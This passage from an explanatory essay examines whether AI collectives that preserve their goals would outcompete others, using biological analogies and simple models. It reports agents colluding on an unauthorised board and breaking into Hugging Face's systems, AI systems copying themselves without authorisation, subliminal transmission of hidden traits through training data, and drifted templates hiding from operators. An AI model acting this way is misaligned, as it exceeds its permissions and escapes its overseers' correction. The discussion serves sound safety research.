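A change in one working copy normally stays in that copy, because an agent's work does not alter its weights. The change can spread if developers train other models on the copy's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such training can pass on a trait even when the output has no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

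*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. Researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, and might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model. It generally didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, the models developers start from to make more specialised versions.

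A collective of copies meets that condition by design. If it trained its next template on the work of its current members, a deviation in some of them could spread to all the new copies, and someone inspecting the training data might find nothing wrong. This would be a particular risk for the kind of firm Patel imagines, in which a central AI absorbs what its specialised copies have learned.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it results from LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. If so, a collective might avoid the problem by training its successors in another way. Researchers cannot check whether LoRA causes the effect in the OpenAI models, because the company does not disclose how its training service works. It is also unclear whether the effect extends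 to changes in goals, which are much more complex than a fondness for cats.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned during six days of work at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

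About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack and about 500 did not, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of the report. The counts alone do not show why the 500 stayed out. Some may have declined, and others may have had nothing to add.

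Far more agents coordinated here than in any of the controlled studies of teams, and their coordination did not serve the developer. In this respect, the 700 agents were like the Cape honeybee clone, whose nearly identical members ruin the colonies they live in. Agents can work well together while departing from their developers' aims, so a lack of conflict within a group is not evidence that the group is doing what anyone intended.

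### Drift across generations

The agents in these games and team tasks worked for a short time. Some could draw on up to 80 earlier rounds or on a memory of past tasks, but they were still the same agents rather than a new generation. The amoebae that evolved into cheaters took up to 31 rounds of growth and fruiting, each started by the survivors of the last. A public-goods game of 15 rounds is closer to a single generation. Any change in an agent's behaviour during such a game comes from its context, and a fresh copy of the template would start without it.

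Researchers could add selection to such games by making the most copies of the agents that earn most. By the reasoning in Frank's formula, selection would favour the agent that pays least within each group, but it would also favour groups that pay more.

This kind of selection changes how common each type of agent is, but it does not test whether one agent's goals would survive repeated learning and copying. To test that, researchers would have to let a template's copies work and learn, make the next template from them, and repeat this many times. They could then measure synchrony by comparing the copies within each generation, and goal fidelity by comparing the latest template with the first.

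## What the cases imply for competition between AI collectives

The argument that goal-preserving AI collectives would outcompete others is based on reasoning from biology, so the biological cases are a fair test of it. The table compares the biological cases with the two AI cases.

| Case | What cheats | What suppresses it | What that costs | Did it allow larger scale? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
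| Slime moulds and fungi | Cells that stay out of the stalk; nuclei that make few spores | Close kinship, most reliably through a start from one cell | Regrowing the whole body; nobody has measured this | Yes: complex bodies evolved only in clonal groups | Spores mix or colonies fuse |
| Animal germlines | Mutant cells that reach the eggs or sperm | Early separation of germ cells | Less variety among the eggs' mitochondria | Unclear: many animals manage without it | Stem cells compete inside the testis |
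| Genomes | Drivers and fast-copying mitochondria | Fair meiosis, suppressor genes, mitochondria from one parent | Probably little | Probably, as a precondition for bodies | A driver spreads before a suppressor does |
| Large animals | Cancer cells | Fewer mutations, cell death, limits on division, immune attack | Early ageing if cells die too readily | Yes, for animals both large and long-lived | Several safeguards fail in one cell, or a tumour infects new hosts |
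| Honeybees | Workers that lay eggs | Other workers, which eat the eggs | Workers' time and some of the queen's eggs | Probably: colonies reach 50,000 | Cape parasites' eggs escape detection |
| Argentine ants | Larvae that become queens (hypothetical) | Competition between small supercolonies; workers are sterile | Unknown | Yes: billions of workers | Competition weakens as supercolonies grow |
| Bacterial mats | Cells that stop making glue | Researchers who pass on only glue-makers | None seen in ten generations | Untested | Cheaters sink the mat |
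| Copied minds (proposed) | Copies whose goals have changed | Tests and replacement from a template | Relearning; less specialisation | Untested | A flaw in the template reaches every copy |
| AI agents, 2025–26 | Agents that free-ride | Habits from training, payments | Payments and checking | Not shown | Agents cooperate on aims their developer did not set |

The largest groups all limit cheating, but in different ways, and none of their methods requires later generations to resemble earlier ones. Germline sequestration comes closest to requiring this, but its link to group size is unclear.

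The comparison is biased towards success. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, points out that lineages destroyed by internal conflict are no longer here to observe, so the stability of living organisms doesn't prove that conflict was harmless. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* states that cooperation has in essence overpowered conflict in all the major transitions, but biologists can list only the transitions that succeeded.

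### Shared goals and internal cheating

The first step of the argument, that stable goals mean fewer internal cheaters, holds if "stable" means that members share the same goals at any given time. Groups of slime moulds and fungi kept cheaters down when their members were alike, whether or not those members resembled their ancestors.

Being alike does not entirely prevent conflict, because copies can agree about one thing and compete over another. Bourke compares a clone with an insect family. In a clone, no cell has a genetic reason to care which cell becomes the egg. In an insect family with faithful parents, the workers agree on helping their mother. But if she dies, each worker would rather replace her than let a sister do it, because a worker is more closely related to her own young than to a sister's.

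If every copy in an AI collective wants the same outcome in the world, none cares which of them becomes the template for the next copies. If each wants to be the template itself, they have a conflict like the one among insect workers over reproduction. An operator who picks the best performer as the next template could encourage this rivalry if the copies know the rule and care about being picked.

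Shared goals give a collective a competitive advantage only if the group that shares them is also the group whose success is at stake. The Cape honeybee clone has hardly any cheaters of its own, but it ruins the colonies it enters.

### From fewer cheaters to larger scale

The evidence for the second step, that fewer cheaters allow larger scale, is mixed. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has argued that conflict played a minimal role when bodies and insect colonies first evolved. In his account, they arose only from groups that no outside genes could enter after the founding pair had formed. Later conflicts were over how a mature group divides its resources, for instance between sons and daughters, and they barely impaired its ability to gather resources. If he is right, removing cheaters would not make a group much better at growing.

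Bourke disagrees, and his examples are persuasive. Each larva that develops into a queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker. Workers that expect to lay eggs may do less of the colony's work, and some leave to lay eggs in other colonies. In some species, workers kill their own queen. Cancer is also a conflict over a body's resources, and it can destroy the body's ability to gather more.

He also defends what he calls the size-complexity hypothesis, in which settling conflicts makes a colony more productive, so it grows, and growth makes the remaining conflicts easier to settle. The evidence in insects is uneven, since Hammond and Keller found no link between colony size and the share of males that workers produce. The hypothesis may also apply poorly to AI, because a worker bee's chance of reproducing shrinks as her colony grows, while an AI copy that can duplicate itself has more computers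 to take over in a larger collective.

*Multicellularity in animals* notes that insect colonies with several queens, or with queens that mate many times, appeared only after workers had become a permanent caste. A sterile ant cannot leave and found a colony, so the group can tolerate lower relatedness. By analogy, an AI collective might need closely shared goals at first, but the need might be much weaker once its members depended on the collective and could not copy themselves.

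Suppressing cheaters therefore allows growth where conflict is the main obstacle, but conflict was not the main one for the small teams of AI agents in the 2025 and 2026 studies.

### Whether the larger collective wins

Some of the best support for the third step, that larger scale wins, comes from human history. As Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen it.

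Argentine ants have displaced smaller societies in the same way, but they have also disappeared from many sites in New Zealand. Small organisms persist beside large ones wherever the two use different resources. Being larger is the most reliable advantage when rivals need the same resource and cannot defend what they hold. Assadi makes the same point about defence for states and other actors, arguing that if defence were much easier than attack, local authorities could ignore competitive pressure and live as they liked.

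The third step is therefore a tendency with large exceptions. It also doesn't favor any particular goals, since a large collective would win in the same way whether or not it had kept its original goals.

### Frozen and updated templates

The fourth step of the argument is that rivals that tolerate goal drift cannot suppress cheaters as well by other means. Honeybee policing, suppressor genes, and Hanson's contracts and property rights are all possible counterexamples, though each has drawbacks. A more direct counterexample is a collective that keeps its members identical while their shared goals change.

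A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration and not a result from the literature, makes the comparison. In each round of work, a share u of the loyal copies turns into cheaters. Cheaters spend some of the collective's resources on copying themselves, so their numbers grow by a factor of 1 + s per round relative to loyal copies. The newest cheaters make up a share u of the collective, those from the round before have grown to u(1 + s), and so on back to the start. Adding these up gives a cheater share after T rounds of about

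u((1 + s)ᵀ − 1) / s

If u is 0.001 and s is 0.1, cheaters make up 1.6% of the collective after 10 rounds and 5.7% after 20. The approximation works only while cheaters are rare. In the full calculation, which allows for the shrinking number of loyal copies, cheaters reach half of the collective after about 48 rounds and 99% after 100.

Three collectives might differ in how they replace their members. The first replaces all its members every ten rounds with copies of a template that never changes. The second also replaces all its members every ten rounds, but its operator revises the template before each replacement. The third never replaces anyone.

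In the first collective, the cheater share climbs to 1.6%, drops to zero and climbs again, averaging about 0.75%. The second collective has exactly the same figures. The third is mostly cheaters by round 50. Refreshing members every 20 rounds instead of every ten nearly triples the average share, to about 2.2%. The template's age makes no difference.

The goals of the first two collectives do diverge. Suppose a template's goals consist of many separate aims and each revision replaces 1% of them. After 100 revisions, only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the original aims remain, yet the cheater share has never exceeded 1.6%.

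The central objection to the argument about AI is that suppressing cheaters requires a collective's members to share goals at any one time, but doesn't require those goals to stay the same over time. In animals, for example, all the cells of a whale descend from one fertilised egg, as did the cells of each of its ancestors, some of which had feet. Each body was genetically uniform, even as the lineage changed greatly over generations.

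Part of this result follows from the model's assumption that a revised template is no more likely to produce cheaters than the original. That assumption could be false, since a template that has passed years of testing may be safer than one its operator finished last week. But this is a reason to test revisions thoroughly, which a collective could do without caring whether the new goals matched the old ones.

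Biology depends on cells copying their DNA very accurately, but mainly to protect against random damage. Selection still removed the whale's feet despite accurate copying. Digital storage already protects AI collectives against random damage easily, whatever goals they store.

Competition may even favour minds that resemble their contemporaries over minds that resemble their ancestors. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines software copies of human minds that people can split into modules for arithmetic, language or decision-making. Modules built to a common standard would work together more easily and earn more, so they would spread. More efficient minds would outcompete those that kept all their own abilities. The pressure towards a shared standard would be strong, and it would not preserve what the first minds cared about.

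The fourth step therefore does not hold in general, but it may hold in particular circumstances. These depend on what happens to a template when competition determines how it is revised.

### What competition does to a template

In a small experiment with language models, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before its task. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

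Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but the agent paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The model wrote the new agent's system prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them about the payments or how well they had done.

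To make money, an agent in the first market had to be right more than 80% of the time, and an agent in the second had to write fewer than 100 tokens. At the start, the agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens, so a typical agent in either market would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. By the last round, accuracy in the first market had risen to 94%. In the second, the agents wrote 160 tokens on average, and their accuracy had fallen to 10%.

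The second market did not reward accuracy. Accuracy fell because this model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, and selection for short answers removed the working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between answer length and accuracy was 0.82. When the researchers instead removed two agents at random each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting tended to improve the prompts and that accuracy in the second market fell despite this.

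In eight of the ten runs of the second market, all the final agents descended from a single founding prompt. Competition made the agents more closely related and moved them away from the task their founders did best, though no agent or operator had decided on the change.

The experiment is more a demonstration than a forecast. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that length and accuracy are correlated, and the experiment changed performance rather than goals. But it makes Hanson's doubt about separating values from skills more concrete. An operator who revises a template by copying whatever earns most may also change traits that nobody measured, through correlations that may be harder to foresee than the one between length and accuracy.

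Careful operators can do better than a blind market, but they also have limits. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, take up a distinction drawn by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry between "breeder" settings, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, and open "ecosystem" settings, in which nobody does. An operator who revises a template is a breeder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of very complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

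### When goal fidelity still helps

Goal fidelity could give a collective an advantage when its parts are too far apart to resynchronise. Suppose a collective sends half its members to another star, and each half keeps revising its own template. If each revision replaces 1% of the aims and the two halves change independently, after 100 revisions each half keeps about 37% of the original aims, and the two share about 13% (0.37 × 0.37). Two halves that kept the same frozen template would still agree completely.

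Argentine ants show that inherited agreement can work without contact. Workers from Europe, Japan and California still accept one another as nestmates because each population has kept nearly the same smell. The shared smell prevents fighting, but it is a recognition signal rather than a shared goal, so it would not make the populations help each other if their interests diverged.

Partners may also want a collective's goals to be predictable. If each revision of a collective's template has a 2% chance of producing a successor that won't honour a treaty, the treaty has only about an even chance of surviving 35 revisions. A collective that could prove its goals had not changed would be a better partner, and it might get loans, alliances and access that its rivals could not. But it would need to preserve only the goals that matter to its partners, just as a firm can keep its contracts for a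 century while changing nearly everything else about itself.

The most serious danger in updating a template is that a cheater becomes the new template. Suppose the second collective in the model makes each new template from a randomly chosen working copy. At each refresh, 1.6% of the copies are cheaters, so the chance of having picked at least one is about 15% after ten refreshes and 55% after 50. The danger is much greater if the collective picks the copy that has gathered the most resources, because cheaters gather more than other copies. Mutations that spread in the testis reach the next generation in the same way.

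In biology, other bodies replace one founded by a cheater. A single AI collective has no such replacements unless it saves its earlier templates. Assadi mentions that operators may be able to reset artificial general intelligence systems to an earlier state if the systems' goals drift.

Resetting works only if someone notices the change, and high synchrony could hide it. If the captured template's only goal is to copy itself, its copies will soon fight over resources, and the change will be easy to notice. If its goal is some new outcome in the world, all its copies will share that goal and cooperate as smoothly as before. The operator could then detect the change only by comparing the new template with an old one, which is a test of fidelity. Even a drift-tolerant collective has a reason to run such tests, because it still needs to know whether a change came from its own decision or from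 a cheater.

### When change helps

A frozen template suits the conditions that existed when its operators made it. When conditions change often, a collective has to revise its skills, and trying to keep its goals fixed as it does so adds work. Suppose two collectives start with the same output, and each upgrade raises it by 10%. The first needs ten weeks per upgrade. The second needs twelve, because it spends two weeks checking that the upgraded version has kept its goals. After five years the first has made 26 upgrades and the second 21, so the first produces about 61% more.

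The example is unfavourable to fidelity because it assumes the checks serve no other purpose. The same two weeks of checking might also uncover a captured template or a dangerous fault, which would matter far more than five upgrades. Whether the checks are worth the time depends on how often updates go wrong, which nobody has measured for AI systems that revise their own successors.

Identical copies also share every weakness. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that genetically diverse insect colonies can resist parasites better and divide their work more efficiently, and that slime mould slugs formed by several clones are larger and travel further than those the clones form separately. An AI collective with a single template lacks this protection. If an attacker has a 5% chance each year of finding a fatal weakness, a collective that never changes its template has about a 36% chance of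 lasting 20 years.

Updating the template fixes only the weaknesses that someone has found, because the new copies are as alike as the old ones and share any that remain. To guard against undiscovered weaknesses, a collective needs several different templates at once, and it loses some synchrony unless it can build different minds with the same goals. The bacteria that evolved to switch between two forms suggest a compromise. The most refined line kept its rapid mutation within a single gene, and a collective might similarly vary only one part of its template.

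### Whether good values can compete

Continued competition between collectives may eliminate the goals that people care about. An optimistic reply is that goals need not affect competitive strength, because a collective that wants to help people can copy a ruthless rival's methods, gather resources just as quickly and spend them on helping people later.

This reply works only if a collective that postpones its real aims keeps them intact until it is ready to act on them. If each revision loses 1% of what remains, less than one part in 20,000 is left after 1,000 revisions, and the collective's resources go to whatever aims have replaced the originals. To avoid this, it must check its successors, while a rival that doesn't care what goals its successors have can skip the checks. In the example above, that rival was ahead by 61% after five years. Wanting its values to last therefore puts a collective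 at a competitive disadvantage, except where goal fidelity attracts partners or prevents capture.

The reply also fails against rivals whose methods a decent collective would refuse to copy. Bostrom describes a future in which the fittest minds do nothing but repetitive work, and another in which minds stop being conscious because consciousness no longer helps them compete. A collective could match such rivals only by giving up what it wanted to protect. He argues that if competition does tend this way, the only remedy would be a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, which could change which traits succeed.

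Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He names three conditions that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He doesn't argue for a particular probability, but he shows how to calculate a lower limit. If at least one of the three conditions is needed to prevent an evolutionary future, and each has an even chance of being absent given that the earlier ones are absent, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

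Competition might stop changing values if one collective became dominant, since that collective could then use the slow and expensive safeguards that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. But its parts could still compete with one another, as genes do in an animal that has no rivals. Assadi also points out that competition may change what the competitors value before any of them can choose the future, so the choice would reflect those changes. A collective that won through rapid revision would preserve the goals it had when it won, which might have little in common with its original ones.

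Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could matter. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close AI is to evolving dangerously on its own. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers, though they accept that this ability did not evolve. For now, companies decide which AI systems to copy, so competition affects AI goals mainly through which systems those companies choose to keep.
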